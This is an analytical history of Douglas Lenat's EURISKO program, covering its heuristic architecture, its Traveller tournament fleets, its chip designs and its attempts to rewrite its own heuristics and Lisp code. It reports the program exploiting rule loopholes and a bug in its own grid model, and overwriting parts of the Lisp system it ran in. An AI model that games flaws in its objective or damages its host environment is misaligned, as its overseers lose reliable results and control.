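EURISKO stored meta-heuristics in the same form as any other heuristic. One rule suggests creating specializations of f if the results of using f are only occasionally useful. If f is the operation of composing two functions, the rule leads to narrower operations, such as composing a function with itself. If f is a heuristic, it leads to narrower heuristics. The rule works on both because operations and heuristics both have the slots it examines.

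The rule was only occasionally useful, so it also applied to itself. When Lenat ran it on itself, it produced 298 new heuristics, of which he judged two potentially useful. Most of the others did the same thing as the original in fewer situations or would essentially never run. A second run with better rules produced far fewer useless ones. Even so, two out of 298 is far below the high percentage of winners he later reported, and it shows that a heuristic can have the right form for variation and still yield mostly worthless variants.

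Lenat had expected no benefit from separating meta-heuristics from other rules. But EURISKO later defined a class of rules that could operate on other rules, and kept the class after finding that these rules took much longer to run on rules than on ordinary concepts. In hindsight, Lenat thought this was clearly because testing a new rule may require the program to create and test a dozen concepts with it.

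### Choosing a topic, a task and a rule

EURISKO ran three nested loops. The outer loop chose a topic, such as number theory or games, the middle loop chose a task within the topic, and the inner loop chose a heuristic to apply to the task. In each loop the program selected something, carried it out and reviewed the result.

AM had a single agenda, but EURISKO had one for each topic, starting with eight topics. When a rule proposed a task about a concept, the program followed the concept's links to more general concepts until it reached a topic, and put the task on that topic's agenda. A task about palindromes, for example, went onto the agendas for both number theory and aesthetics. If an agenda had more than four times the average number of tasks, a rule could recommend splitting it into about three. Other rules merged agendas that had become too small.

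The program stayed with a topic for minutes or, rarely, days of processor time. Lenat reasoned that discoveries in a field come in bursts with dull periods between them, so a program that moved on at the first dull period would make only superficial discoveries. The user could also make the broadest choice of what to study by selecting a topic, which then received much more weight than the others. For the work on fleet design, someone selected "games" with a cursor.

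To choose a task, EURISKO first re-examined the reasons for the one at the top of the agenda. Reasons often go out of date while a task waits, but new ones seldom appear during the review, so a rating can fall but hardly ever rises. Suppose the top three tasks have ratings of 700, 650 and 600. If the first falls to 500 on review, it goes back into the list, and the program reviews the second. If that one falls only to 640, the program chooses it, because every other task is rated 600 or lower. The program can therefore find the best task without reviewing the whole agenda.

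EURISKO then collected the heuristics attached to the task's concept and to that concept's generalizations. Lenat again estimated their number at about the logarithm of the total number of heuristics. This estimate is rough, judging by AM, which Lenat and Harris reported typically found 30 to 40 relevant rules for a task out of about 250. The base-2 logarithm of 250 is about 8.

The heuristics also formed a hierarchy. The top held very general methods, such as generate-and-test and hill climbing (making small changes and keeping those that help), and the bottom held hundreds of rules about particular things, such as perfect numbers. EURISKO could run the general methods, but few of them produced a useful result, so their worth was low. Other things being equal, the program chose a specific rule over a more general one.

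EURISKO ran its rules differently depending on the situation. If time was short, it checked early whether each rule had enough time and memory, but for a vital task it might skip this check. If many rules were potentially relevant, it might test one condition of each rule and then sort them. If the user was impatient, it ran the printing actions first.

Afterwards the program reviewed how many rules had succeeded and how long they had taken, and considered whether the task should go back on the agenda. It usually put a failed task back along with new tasks that might remove the obstacle, and it raised the failed task's priority if those succeeded. Its review of a single rule was simpler, recording only such things as the time and memory the rule used and the units it created.

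These loops were also units, and EURISKO recorded how long each step normally took. It could therefore detect when a step had probably entered an endless loop, or when the "quick" test in a new rule was slower than the thorough one. Lenat had originally represented the loops as units so that the program could improve its own control code, but its attempts always led to bugs.

### Lenat's theory of heuristics

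Lenat's theory starts from continuity, the assumption that similar actions suit similar situations. In *The Nature of Heuristics*, Lenat treats appropriateness as a function of an action and a situation that changes smoothly with both and does not change over time. If so, it makes sense to reason by analogy, accept approximate answers, and remember rules that would have helped in the past. For heuristics to be useful, a field must also be observable and stable. People can record stock prices, but the prices may change too fast for a rule about them to remain useful. The positions of molecules in a gas are neither observable nor stable.

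In the theory, a rule's usefulness can be drawn as a curve across a range of tasks. For example, the rule of asking an expert when the program does not know the answer wastes time on trivial questions, which the program could settle faster by itself. The rule works well on moderately difficult questions but is a poor choice for very hard ones, because a detailed simulation may do better than any expert. Lenat expected that making the "then" part of a rule more specific would usually make the rule more powerful over a narrower range of tasks. A more specific "if" part could exclude the tasks on which the rule did harm.

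He described these curves as a metaphor. There was no procedure for plotting them and no agreement about what the axes should measure. But the expected trade-off between generality and power has a testable consequence, which is that the specific rules in a hierarchy should be more powerful than the general ones above them.

Lenat, Herbert Simon and Woody Bledsoe examined AM's 243 heuristics and found that they formed a hierarchy twelve levels deep, but that most of the specific rules were no more powerful than the general ones above them. They reduced the set to fewer than fifty rules on four levels. For example, a rule to hit a noisy projector adds nothing to a rule to hit any device that malfunctions, but a rule to hit a particular model on its right side when it hums is worth keeping because it may reflect knowledge of where the motor sits. Lenat gave EURISKO fifty heuristics that covered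 most of AM's set, and the program reproduced many of AM's mathematical results.

This was a problem for a program that makes new rules by specializing old ones. Lenat replied that usefulness has several dimensions. For instance, favoring tasks similar to the last one made AM look more intelligent to observers but slowed its discoveries. With several measures of usefulness and several ways to order tasks, a specialized rule has many curves and needs to improve only one of them. This lets the prediction stand but makes it very hard to refute.

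Lenat also replied that rules are related in many ways besides generality, such as whether one rule can trigger another. In December 1980 he only expected some of these relationships to give deeper hierarchies. By April 1981 he reported that the triggering relationship among AM's rules had a depth of about thirty.

According to the theory, new heuristics come from three sources. A program can specialize a general rule, for example by adding an exception. It can generalize from particular cases, using past successes to form rules that propose steps and past failures to form rules that exclude them. Lenat thought this explained why most heuristics in search programs only prune, since failures are much more common than successes. A program can also work by analogy, either adapting a rule from another field or imitating the way someone found that rule.

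Lenat wrote that his results led him to favor analogy over generalization and specialization as a way to make new heuristics. His main argument is that the hierarchy of heuristics is shallow, and if generalizing and specializing rules yields little, analogy may yield more. But the experiments he describes count only heuristics made by specialization, so they do not compare analogy with the other two methods.

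In one experiment, Lenat tested a single rule by removing it. The rule created new slots for recording how the concepts in good conjectures were related. With the rule, EURISKO conjectured that the middle class spends all its income. It never reached that conjecture without the rule, so the rule was necessary in that run. This is weak evidence that such slots are valuable in general, because Lenat had given the program caricatured data about incomes and spending.

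The theory's most ambitious claim is that a collection of heuristics is enough to guide every step of discovery, including the search for new heuristics and new representations. Lenat made this the last step in the model on which he based EURISKO, but it was an assumption, and showing that it held would require runs in which people did not supply the missing guidance. When Lenat applied the specializing rule to itself, he had to write four more pruning rules by hand before the program stopped considering all the harmful results.

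## EURISKO's results in fleet design, chip design and simulated evolution

Lenat applied EURISKO to several fields outside mathematics, and in most of them he judged the results himself. The main exception was a war game. He entered fleets designed with the program in a national tournament in 1981 and 1982, and won both times.

### The game and its search space

Traveller is a science-fiction game from Game Designers' Workshop. In its Trillion Credit Squadron tournaments, each player spent an imaginary trillion credits on a fleet of spaceships, and the fleets then fought in pairs. Lenat played in the tournaments at Origins, a games convention held over the July 4 weekend, in San Mateo, California, in 1981 and in Baltimore in 1982. Each tournament had six knockout rounds, enough for 64 players.

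The rules filled well over a hundred pages with costs and constraints. A player first designed individual ships, for instance by weighing armor against agility or deciding which systems needed backups, and then combined them into a fleet that had to meet certain conditions. collins355, in *The infamous Eurisko fleet from 1981*, and other players on the same forum have collected that year's conditions. The fleet could have no more than 200 pilots and had to be able to make a faster-than-light jump of a certain range. Streamlined ships, which could refuel from the atmosphere of a gas giant, had to hold at least a tenth of the fleet's fuel.

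Once a battle began, players had few decisions to make, and Lenat called most battles tactically trivial. Players in the forum discussion *Eurisko and TCS* broadly agree that fleet designs decide most battles. One argues, however, that it is hard to write a program that chooses well which ships to put in the front line and which enemies to shoot at.

Lenat estimated that each ship had about 50 parameters with about ten possible values each, and that a fleet could contain up to 100 different ships. That gives 10^50 designs for one ship and (10^50)^100, or 10^5000, for a fleet of 100. The order of the ships does not matter, which divides the total by about 10^158, and the rules exclude many combinations, but far too many remain for any program to try them all. Even a fleet limited to six designs, as the winning one was, allows about 10^300 combinations.

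The space of possible fleets is too large to search exhaustively, but a good fleet may still be easy to find. Simon's burglar could find a safe's combination easily when each dial clicked at its correct setting. Fleet design is similarly easier the more often a small improvement to a fleet produces a better result in battle.

### How EURISKO designed a fleet

Lenat supplied nearly everything EURISKO knew about the game. He entered 146 units by hand, most of them about weapons, defenses and types of damage, and each took about half a page to describe. His unit for the energy gun dates from 4 June 1981, a month before the tournament. He also wrote three heuristics for running simulated battles. They checked whether a battle was over, projected the winner from the trend in the two sides' strength, and looked for stalemates.

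The starting fleet had twenty large ships, each fairly fast and moderately armored, with some small weapons and one huge gun. Most of Lenat's opponents brought something similar. The game's designers had also settled on about twenty very large ships, using linear programming, a mathematical method for finding the best option under a set of constraints. EURISKO then repeated the following steps:

1. Change the fleet, for example by altering the number, size or weapons of the ships, and discard the result if it breaks the rules of the game.
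2. Simulate a battle between two fleets, which took between 2 and 30 minutes.
3. List the differences between the fleets and form several general rules, each of which would be enough to favor the winner.
4. Check these rules against earlier battles. If more than one survives, design new fleets that each follow one rule and break the others, and have them fight.
5. Use the surviving rules to restrict later changes.

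Sometimes fleet A beat B, B beat C and C beat A. EURISKO treated such a circle as a sign that small changes would no longer help, so it kept all the rules involved, lowered their worth, and tried a very different fleet next.

At first, EURISKO changed its fleet designs at random. It soon found that more ships, smaller ships and heavier armor all helped. It turned these patterns into rules specific to this game, and mostly to that year's version of it. A more general rule was that the right choice is almost always "nearly—but not quite—extreme". For example, the main ships had an agility of 2, slightly above the minimum, and the fleet had 96 ships, slightly below the maximum of 100.

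Over many simulated battles, EURISKO lowered its rating of the energy gun as a weapon from 500 to 100, because a ship could carry enough armor to be immune to it. It lowered a separate rating, for how useful the gun's unit was to the program, only from 500 to 400, after looking for analogies with other weapons and finding little. EURISKO also concluded that a weapon that cannot hit at one of the two possible ranges is probably not worth buying in quantity. Lenat considered this a good rule that the program had reached by mistake. Energy guns cannot hit at long range, but they had failed mainly because of armor. EURISKO's method of comparing winners with losers could therefore pick out the wrong cause.

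By August 1982 EURISKO had spent 1,300 hours of processor time on fleet design. Johnson (1984), in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*, says it simulated about 10,000 battles before the first tournament, which is compatible with that total if the average battle took no more than eight minutes. Lenat left the program running overnight on one or more Xerox workstations and reviewed the results after about every twelve hours of machine time, or roughly a hundred times in all. He removed heuristics that he considered invalid or undesirable and rewarded the ones he understood and liked.

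### The winning fleet of 1981

The *Journal of the Travellers' Aid Society*, a magazine about the game, printed the winning fleet in its tenth issue. Munn, Clark and colleagues discussed the fleet on a mailing list in 1995 (*HG Starships*). Clark, who had the issue, reported that the article called the fleet the "most unique" and did not mention a computer. The magazine is therefore good evidence of the win and the design, but not of EURISKO's part in either.

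The fleet had six classes of ship. The roles in this table are what players on collins355's forum infer from the rules.

| Class | Number | Tons | Agility | Price (billion credits) | Probable role |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eurisko | 75 | 11,100 | 2 | 13.0 | Main battle line, with heavy armor and many small missiles |
| Garter | 4 | 12,000 | 4 | 17.6 | Armed tanker |
| Cisor | 4 | 19,980 | 0 | 22.3 | Carries a large meson gun, to destroy armored ships |
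| Queller | 3 | 19,600 | 0 | 27.8 | Carries a large particle accelerator, to destroy small agile ships |
| Wasp | 7 | 1,000 | 6 | 0.9 | Almost impossible to hit |
| Bee | 3 | 99 | 0 | 0.1 | Small fighter |

These prices add up to about 1.23 trillion credits, which is over the budget. If every ship after the first in its class cost 20% less, the total would be 0.998 trillion, so the list probably leaves out a discount for building in quantity.

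The list supports the main points of Lenat's account. It has 96 ships, of which 75 are slow, heavily armored and nearly identical, with cheap hulls made from hollowed-out asteroids. It also fits one of the tricks Lenat described. The fleet had to include ships for refueling, which players normally kept out of the fighting. Lenat wrote that a heuristic about making two parts coincide, the same rule that turns multiplication into squaring, "caused us to consider" using warships as tankers. Front-line ships with moderate damage could then swap places with healthy warships in the rear. By the list's figures, the four Garters held only about 6% of the fuel in the fleet's internal tanks. With the Quellers, which were also streamlined, the share is 13%, which meets the requirement of a tenth.

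The details match less well. Lenat described the small agile ship as having "no offense whatsoever", and in one account called it unarmored, but the Wasp in the list carries missiles and has the same armor rating as the main battle ships. He described the ship meant to destroy such vessels as medium-sized and unarmored, but the Queller is one of the largest in the fleet and has some armor. He also wrote as if the fleet had a single unhittable ship, but the list has seven. He left the four Cisors out of his account of the tournament fleet, although players on the forum regard them as the only ships in the fleet that could destroy an armored opponent.

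Two other tricks are hard to find in the list. One exploited the casualty rule, under which a hit reduced a ship's crew to the next lower power of ten, for example from 370 to 100. EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit still left enough people to run the ship. The main ships of 1981 had crews of 131, and the list records no class with a crew of 101, so this trick may come from another design or from the following year.

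The other trick was a fighter that needed no carrier, because it had just enough equipment to reach the battle and then discarded it. The Wasps and Bees could not make a jump on their own, so Lenat may have meant the main battle ships, which held 555 tons of fuel inside the hull and ten times as much in external drop tanks that they could jettison. Lenat wrote that EURISKO found this tactic more or less by accident and did not recognize its importance.

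### How the battles went

Lenat gave a round-by-round account of what he called the most common battle. The opponent had about 20 large ships, each with one enormous gun, low armor and fairly high agility. In the first exchange of fire, the opponent sank 15 of EURISKO's 96 ships and lost 5, leaving it with 15 ships against EURISKO's 81. After the second exchange it had 11 against 70, and after two more it had 1 against 46. EURISKO won in the fifth exchange.

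In the first exchange, each of the opponent's ships sank 0.75 enemy ships on average, and each of EURISKO's sank about 0.05, so each of the opponent's ships was about 14 times as effective. In *Eurisko and TCS*, Pete attributes EURISKO's success to Lanchester's law, a simple model of attrition in which the strength of a force grows with the square of its numbers. EURISKO had 4.8 times as many ships, and the square of 4.8 is about 23, which outweighs the factor of 14.

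When Lenat wrote that ships "sank", he may have included ships that were only disarmed. Players on collins355's forum explain that small missiles could strip a large ship of its weapons but not destroy it. Most of EURISKO's ships also carried a single laser among their many missile batteries, and Lenat wrote that its only purpose was to absorb damage. A participant in the 1995 discussion suspected that all the fleet's weak extra weapons had the same purpose. Under the rules, the player whose ship was hit chose which system in a category to lose, so a useless weapon could be given up in place of a useful one.

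It is also unclear how often the "most common" battle occurred. According to Lenat, the second opponent did some calculations and resigned without firing, and later opponents gave up during the first or second exchange, so only the first battle can have been fought to the end. The other wins show that the opponents, who knew the rules, expected to lose.

In the final, EURISKO faced a fleet much like its own, with heavy armor, few large guns and low agility, and Lenat won with a ship the enemy could not hit. EURISKO had discovered the value of such a ship when the only survivor of an otherwise terrible fleet was a lifeboat that the enemy could not hit, round after round. The program made a rule of including one, and a more general heuristic then led it to look for something that could destroy such a ship. It found a design with the best possible guidance computer, very weak engines and one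 huge accelerator. Players usually ignored accelerators because they did little damage to heavy armor, but they were very easy to aim.

Lenat explained to the finalist that if EURISKO's side were losing, it could leave only the fast ship in the front line, withdraw the others for repairs, and then start the battle again, repeating this until it was winning. The finalist had neither a fast ship nor a weapon that could destroy one, and surrendered after a few calculations. Pete considers the main fleet fair under the rules but thinks the referee should have disallowed this tactic, which would have forced the two armored fleets to fight and made the result less certain.

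Some players think the organizers should not have admitted the fleet, because its ships relied on drop tanks to make the required jump. Others in the same discussion quote the 1981 conditions, which required the fleet to be able to jump to the battle but did not require it to be able to leave. On this reading the fleet was legal, although it would have made little sense in a longer campaign.

### New rules and a second win

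For 1982, the organizers banned repairs during battle, which made the unhittable ship almost useless, and no longer let ships swap places with tankers instantly. According to Johnson, the final rules appeared only about a week before the tournament. Lenat told him that a week would have been too little time in the first year, but that EURISKO could now reuse its more general heuristics.

One of these was the "nearly extreme" rule, which quickly led to a ship with massive weapons and almost no defense. Most of the other ships were very fast and had no armor, the reverse of the year before. The new rules had also created new loopholes. For example, a damaged ship would fire on itself and sink so that it did not reduce the fleet's agility. Lenat reached the final again, and the opponent resigned without firing.

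This is some evidence that what EURISKO had learned carried over to a changed problem, but Lenat also had another year's experience by then. He did not run the program from scratch under the new rules to see how much its old heuristics had helped. The 1982 rules also allowed more advanced technology, which made engine power, and therefore agility, much cheaper, as a player points out in *Trillion Credit Squadron, the 1981 tournament!* These lower prices may explain the change from slow ships to fast ones as much as the "nearly extreme" rule does.

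There is also less evidence for the second win. The 1981 design is in print, but Hobby Pages' *Note to Self* (2025) reports a failed search for the 1982 fleet, and Pete could not find it either. Later retellings have mixed up the two fleets. For instance, a magazine article quoted by players describes the slow, armored fleet of 1981 as a swarm of small, agile spacecraft.

Lenat wrote in 1982 that he looked forward to the next tournament, for which the organizers had decided to ban drop tanks. He later told Johnson that the organizers had threatened to end the tournaments if he entered again and won, so he withdrew.

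### What the wins show

The wins are good evidence that both fleets were very strong under the rules at the time. The 1981 fleet was very different from the one Lenat had started with. Neither he nor anyone else connected with the program had played the game before the tournament, so he probably did not have the final design in mind when he wrote the 146 units.

It is harder to say how much of the credit belongs to EURISKO. Lenat gave himself 60% and the program 40%, and added that neither could have won alone. He credited EURISKO with all the innovative designs and with recognizing the value of most of them. His own part included recognizing the rest and catching errors that would have wasted much of the program's time. The percentages are only his impression. A participant in the online discussion *Replicating Douglas Lenat's Traveller TCS win with publicly-known techniques* suspects that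 even 40% overstates the program's share, since Lenat wanted to promote it. The logs of what he deleted and rewarded at each review would be better evidence than either estimate.

A larger gap is that Lenat did not compare EURISKO with a simpler search. He could have given the same simulator and starting fleet to a program that made random changes and kept whatever won. He argued that the space of possible fleets was too large for systematic or random sampling to succeed, but a program that improves one fleet step by step does not sample the whole space. Such a program might also find the earliest patterns EURISKO found, such as more ships and more armor. EURISKO's rules may have made the search much faster, or they may have mainly described changes the search would have made without them. Programmers have since recovered EURISKO's code, so the comparison may still be possible.

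The runner-up of 1981 offers a rough substitute. Lenat reported that this player's fleet was similar to EURISKO's but less extreme, and Hobby Pages argues that this fleet would also have beaten the conventional ones. If the player designed it without a comparable program, a person could find most of the winning idea. EURISKO's distinctive contribution would then be the special ships and tricks it added to that idea, including the unhittable ship that decided the final.

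Lenat called these discoveries loopholes and unrealistic interactions between rules, and thought that few of them would apply to real naval design. He also thought EURISKO benefited from having no common sense to mislead it, while most players copied what works in real navies. The wins are weak evidence that it could discover anything about the world outside the rulebook, because it searched for whatever its simulator rewarded, and in this case the tournament rewarded the same things.

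Lenat's claim that the 1981 win made EURISKO the top-ranked player in the United States goes beyond the evidence. Hobby Pages lists three national tournaments that year, with three different winners and no play-off. The blog's author thinks EURISKO would have beaten the other two winners, who had conventional fleets, but nobody tested this. Even at the same level of technology, EURISKO's fleet may have had weaknesses that its opponents did not exploit. In *Eurisko and TCS*, one experienced player argues that small fighters and frigates would beat it, and another replies that the fighters could hardly hit anything.

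### Three-dimensional chips

Lenat's other main success was in designing chips with several stacked layers of circuits. He worked with James Gibbons, a professor at Stanford's Center for Integrated Systems, and W. R. Sutherland. EURISKO generated a device, worked out how its outputs depended on its inputs, tried to recognize a useful function, and rated the device. A device was worth keeping if it was better than known ones in some respect, such as size, speed or power use, even if slightly worse in others.

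At first the program worked at the level of electric charges moving through semiconductors. It built devices by placing regions of different materials side by side and applying electric fields. It soon rediscovered well-known components, including the silicon diode and the MOSFET, the standard transistor in modern chips. Lenat's explanation was that these components were "short sentences" in the language he had given the program. The explanation is the same as for AM's early success, and it means the rediscoveries partly reflect how well people had chosen the vocabulary.

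Gibbons decided that this level was too low, and the team began describing devices as arrangements of paths that conduct or do not conduct. If the program found an interesting arrangement, Gibbons could look for a way to build it. He therefore contributed both the level of description and the judgment of what was physically possible. Lenat and his colleagues first tried systematic searches, from which they mainly learned how large the space was. They then returned to heuristics, and EURISKO almost immediately produced its best-known device using rules that favored symmetry.

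The device has two pieces of metal as inputs, two regions of n-type semiconductor, two of p-type, and a channel between them. The n-type regions are connected if at least one input is high, and the p-type regions are connected if at least one is low. This gives two logical functions at once:

| Inputs | Path between n-type regions (OR) | Path between p-type regions (NAND) |
|---|---|---|
| Both low | Off | On |
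| One high, one low | On | On |
| Both high | On | Off |

When one input is high and the other is low, the two currents cross at right angles in the same channel. Copies of the device also fit together in three dimensions and share their parts, so in a large stack each copy needs only one region of each type. The symmetry that suggested the device probably explains why it stacks so neatly. Lenat used it as the basic building block of his layered chip designs. EURISKO described devices that used it as extremely small and fast but difficult to manufacture.

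Lenat's main paper on EURISKO does not report that anyone had built the cross-shaped device or measured its speed. Someone did build an inverter, a circuit that turns a 1 into a 0 and a 0 into a 1, in which a single piece of metal controls one gate above it and another below. Lenat called it the first successfully fabricated chip of this layered kind and presented it as another use of the heuristic about making two parts coincide. But Gibbons and a colleague, K. F. Lee, had published an inverter of this type in 1980, and in 1982 Lenat still described chip design as the most recent field he had given EURISKO. The inverter was therefore probably a human design that fits the heuristic, rather than something the program discovered.

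Another result came from a bug. One of EURISKO's heuristics splits a definition made of several conditions and studies the parts separately. When EURISKO applied it to a test for neighboring regions on a grid, it dropped the conditions that checked for the edge of the grid, so cells at the right-hand edge counted as neighbors of cells at the left-hand edge. With this altered definition, EURISKO found a remarkably small flip-flop, a circuit that stores one bit. Lenat noticed the error when he examined the design, then realized that the circuit would work if built in three dimensions as a Möbius strip, a band with a half-twist and its ends joined. The program had exploited a fault in its own model of a chip, much as it had exploited faults in the rules of the war game.

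Lenat reported that about one in 500 plausible candidates was interesting, and that the chip work took ten times as much computer time as fleet design, which puts it at more than 10,000 hours. He did not report how many candidates the systematic searches had needed for each interesting device, so how much the heuristics helped cannot be judged from the one-in-500 figure. Gibbons's expertise made him a better judge of the results than Lenat alone would have been, but he was also a partner in the work, so his judgment was not as independent as a tournament result.

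### Simulated evolution and Go

EURISKO also ran a simulation in which imaginary animals competed and the fittest produced offspring with mutations. Lenat compared random mutations with mutations guided by heuristics, a kind of comparison missing from the fleet design work. The animals improved rapidly with heuristics but hardly at all with random mutation.

Some of the heuristics were simple records of which changes went together. If an improved animal had changes in two traits, EURISKO made later mutations of the first more likely to alter the second as well. It learned, for example, to pair a weaker ability to fight with a greater sensitivity to nearby predators. Eventually an animal could gain a set of matching traits in a single generation, such as thicker and whiter fur, more fat and smaller ears. Linking the traits made such combinations far more likely. If four traits change independently,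 each with a one-in-a-hundred chance of changing in the right direction, all four will do so at once only once in a hundred million births.

Lenat's summary doesn't give the number of runs, population size, number of generations or amount of improvement, so a reader cannot tell how large the advantage was. The poor result for random mutation also needs an explanation, because random mutation and selection make steady progress in many other simulations. If a single change was useless unless several others came with it, the simulation was unusually favorable to heuristics that link changes. Lenat suggested that real organisms might have something like these heuristics in their DNA, but called this a radical hypothesis and said nobody knew whether it was biologically valid.

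EURISKO's work on Go tested whether general advice about games could transfer to a new one. The program received a few broad strategies, including the feint, the trap and the pin, which were taken from chess and bridge by someone who did not know the rules of Go. EURISKO used these strategies and found more specific versions for Go. Lenat admitted that its level of play "was never very high", and he gave no results against opponents of known strength. The trial shows that the program could apply the advice, but not that the advice improved its play.

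### Which fields suit a discovery program

Lenat used these results to describe the kind of field where a discovery program is likely to do well. His first condition was that people should have explored the field as little as possible. A program that lacks human breadth of knowledge has more to gain in a new field than from looking for what generations of experts have missed. In a mature field, people have also developed a good notation, and a programmer is likely to build it into the program without noticing how much it contributes to the discoveries. Lenat applied this criticism to AM, whose later discovery of arithmetic he thought had little significance because the program started with bags, the natural way to represent the inputs of arithmetic operations.

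The program must also be able to experiment, and the search space must be too large for a person to search by hand. The field should contain many kinds of objects and operations, with many relationships between them, and it should lack exact methods so that rules of thumb are useful. Propositional logic, which deals with statements joined by words such as "and" and "or", is a poor choice because only a few heuristics apply to it and people already know them. A discovery program must generate, prune and evaluate candidates. A fixed procedure can do one or two of these jobs, but if it can do all three, the field does not need heuristics. The notation must also suit the program's variation operators, a condition called representation match, which Lenat counted among his most crucial conclusions.

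Lenat argued that the best fields for discovering heuristics, as well as concepts, are those that meet these conditions to an extreme degree. If a field is so new that it has no rules of thumb, any useful rule the program finds will be a contribution.

Fleet design and chip design met the criteria best, and Lenat thought EURISKO had found valuable concepts and heuristics in both. The results in elementary mathematics were worse. EURISKO considered about a thousand new concepts in 500 hours and found 200 of them interesting, but Lenat said nobody would need a program if one in five concepts were interesting. The run also produced no powerful new heuristics specific to mathematics.

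However, errors in the rules or the simulator are likely to have gone unnoticed in a field that few people have explored and that exists entirely inside a computer. The lifeboat tactic and the Möbius-strip circuit both came from such errors. A loophole that the referee accepts is a valid way to win a game, but a chip also has to work when someone builds it. Lenat nevertheless thought that three-dimensional chips met his criteria best, and he chose them as EURISKO's next focus.

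## EURISKO's attempts to improve its own heuristics and code

EURISKO could change its heuristics, its slot types, its Lisp functions, and its control loop. It added some useful heuristics and slot types. It made a few improvements to its Lisp code but also introduced many errors, and every change it made to its control loop caused a bug.

### Heuristics and slots from the mathematics run

The most complete figures are for mathematics, the first field Lenat gave the program. EURISKO began with about 200 concepts from set theory and number theory. It had found most of the number theory concepts itself, but Lenat had tidied them by hand, for example by replacing a slow factoring algorithm with a fast one. In 500 hours, EURISKO evaluated a thousand new concepts and rated 200 of them as interesting. People agreed that those 200 were interesting, and Lenat counted 11 valuable heuristics and 7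 useful kinds of slot among them.

That is one heuristic every 45 hours. Lenat does not say how many of the thousand candidates were heuristics, so the success rate for heuristics alone is unknown. EURISKO rarely tried to make heuristics or slots, but the attempts were slow and took about a quarter of its time in mathematics. If that share held throughout the run, each of the 18 successes took an average of about seven hours.

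One new heuristic was to look for a fast algorithm for an inverse operation, even if the program would use that operation only once. EURISKO formed it after a couple of cases in which an operation was fast and its inverse slow. For instance, multiplying two numbers was quick, but finding every factorization of a number took longer than looking for a better algorithm would have. The rule is sensible, though so few cases are weak support for the "only once" part. It also concerns saving computer time, and would apply equally well outside mathematics.

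None of the 11 was a powerful rule about sets or numbers, the kind AM had lacked. Lenat suggested that great minds had left little to find in elementary mathematics, or that he had organized the program's mathematical knowledge too rigidly. The first suggestion explains why EURISKO found no rule new to mathematicians, but not why it failed to rediscover rules they already used, as AM had done with their concepts.

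Chip design may have been more productive. Useful rules from that work include running wires north–south in every second metal layer and east–west in the others. But Lenat introduces these as rules that "we now have", so it is unclear whether the program or the team found them.

Four of the seven new slots were for heuristics only. Three held conditions for recognizing a new function that always gave the same output, returned its input unchanged, or did the same as the function it came from. EURISKO needed these slots because so many of its new functions were trivial in these ways. The fourth held the conjectures that a heuristic makes. EURISKO then added two more slots to record how often the conjecture-making part of a heuristic ran and how often it ended in an error.

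### Learning from a failed change

Lenat gives one detailed example of EURISKO learning how to make better heuristics. A heuristic called H12 had often succeeded, which triggered a general rule that an operation with many successes is worth generalizing. EURISKO treated heuristics as a kind of operation, so it added the task of generalizing H12 to its agenda. When it reached the task, another rule created a new version, H12′, by changing the AND that joined the conditions in H12's slot for potential relevance to OR.

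Suppose, for illustration, that H12 was potentially relevant if the current task concerned an operation and that operation had known examples. H12′ would need only one of these conditions to be true, so it would pass this quick test much more often. But its quick test took about as long as H12's, and it passed the slower test for true relevance no more often, so the change only sent more unsuitable cases to the slower test.

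EURISKO detected the failure, deleted H12′, and wrote several heuristics that would each have prevented it from surviving. Lenat lists three:

- Never replace AND with OR in an "if" slot of a heuristic.
- Never generalize the slot for potential relevance.
- Never change the main connective in a slot.

A single failure is equally consistent with all three rules, although the third forbids far more than the first. EURISKO had information that most such rules would be wrong or too extreme, so it followed each one only some of the time and recorded the results. A program that always obeyed a rule forbidding a change would never encounter a case where that change helped. In the end EURISKO kept the first rule and a variant of the second.

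In this example, the program does a job that Lenat had previously done by hand, when he wrote four pruning rules to stop a self-applied heuristic from producing harmful variants. But both surviving rules only exclude bad changes. Lenat also gives no figures showing how often EURISKO used them or whether its later heuristics improved, so the benefit could have been small.

### Splitting an overfull slot

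EURISKO could create new slots when an existing kind of slot held too many entries. For example, units for devices had a slot called Parts, which held few entries until EURISKO began to design chips with dozens or even hundreds of parts. When a kind of slot held, on average, at least three times as many entries as slots in general, one heuristic led EURISKO to add to its agenda the task of dividing that slot into more specialized ones.

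When the program reached the task, a second heuristic suggested how to divide the entries. It looked for a set of tests that would cover them all, for example by grouping entries with the same format, the same use or a similar structure. Format worked best because gates, doped regions, channel regions and wires each had a recognizable format. EURISKO replaced Parts with a separate slot for each group. It later proposed dividing the slot for a device's terminals in a similar way, into inputs and groups in which exactly one terminal could be an output.

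After such a split, EURISKO could adapt rules about parts in general to gates or wires, and a rule about gates no longer had to search a list of everything in the device. Lenat considered these splits one of the most important things the program could do in the long run, though they happened rarely. The Parts example is modest, however, because whoever chose the formats had already distinguished gates from wires, and EURISKO turned that distinction into slots.

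### Changes to Lisp functions

EURISKO ran on Interlisp, a version of Lisp. It had units for 200 of Interlisp's most common functions and for about half of its own functions. Lenat had hoped to describe every function EURISKO used, so that it could monitor and rewrite all of them.

The Interlisp function EQ checks whether two expressions are the same object in memory, while EQUAL checks whether they have the same contents. Two separate copies of the list (A B) are EQUAL but not EQ. Nobody had told EURISKO how the functions were related, but it collected examples of both and correctly conjectured that EQ was a special case of EQUAL.

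One of EURISKO's heuristics then suggested that EQUAL might run faster if it tried EQ first. To Lenat's surprise, it did. EQUAL does not need to compare the contents of its arguments when both are the same object, but a small bug in Interlisp-D made it slow in this case. Programmers fixed the bug immediately. This is some of the better evidence for EURISKO's abilities, because the fault was in software that other people used and anyone could measure the improvement.

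The program was much less successful with its own code. It looked for places where it could replace EQUAL with EQ, or the reverse. Lenat had chosen between the two with some care, so most changes to EQUAL were useless and most changes to EQ introduced bugs, because tests that should have accepted a copy now rejected it. A few changes did improve the code.

These changes fit the general heuristic that a function that can often replace another and uses fewer resources should be used wherever possible. From this, EURISKO derived the rule that a programmer should use EQ instead of EQUAL, if possible, to save time. Lenat recognized this as a valid rule of Lisp programming. But the rule does not help with the difficult part, which is determining when the replacement is possible.

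EURISKO next defined the class of structures that can be EQUAL without being EQ. Everything outside this class turned out to be Lisp atoms, the indivisible items from which programmers build lists. With this concept, EURISKO began overwriting the part of an atom that, in a list, would point to the remaining elements. This damaged the Lisp system in which EURISKO was running, and Lenat found it hard to prevent.

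The program also found that it could join lists faster with NCONC than with APPEND. NCONC saves time by altering the original list instead of copying it, so it can corrupt any other structure that uses that list. EURISKO formed a class of fast but dangerous functions from cases like these, and Lenat thought the concept was useful for Lisp programmers.

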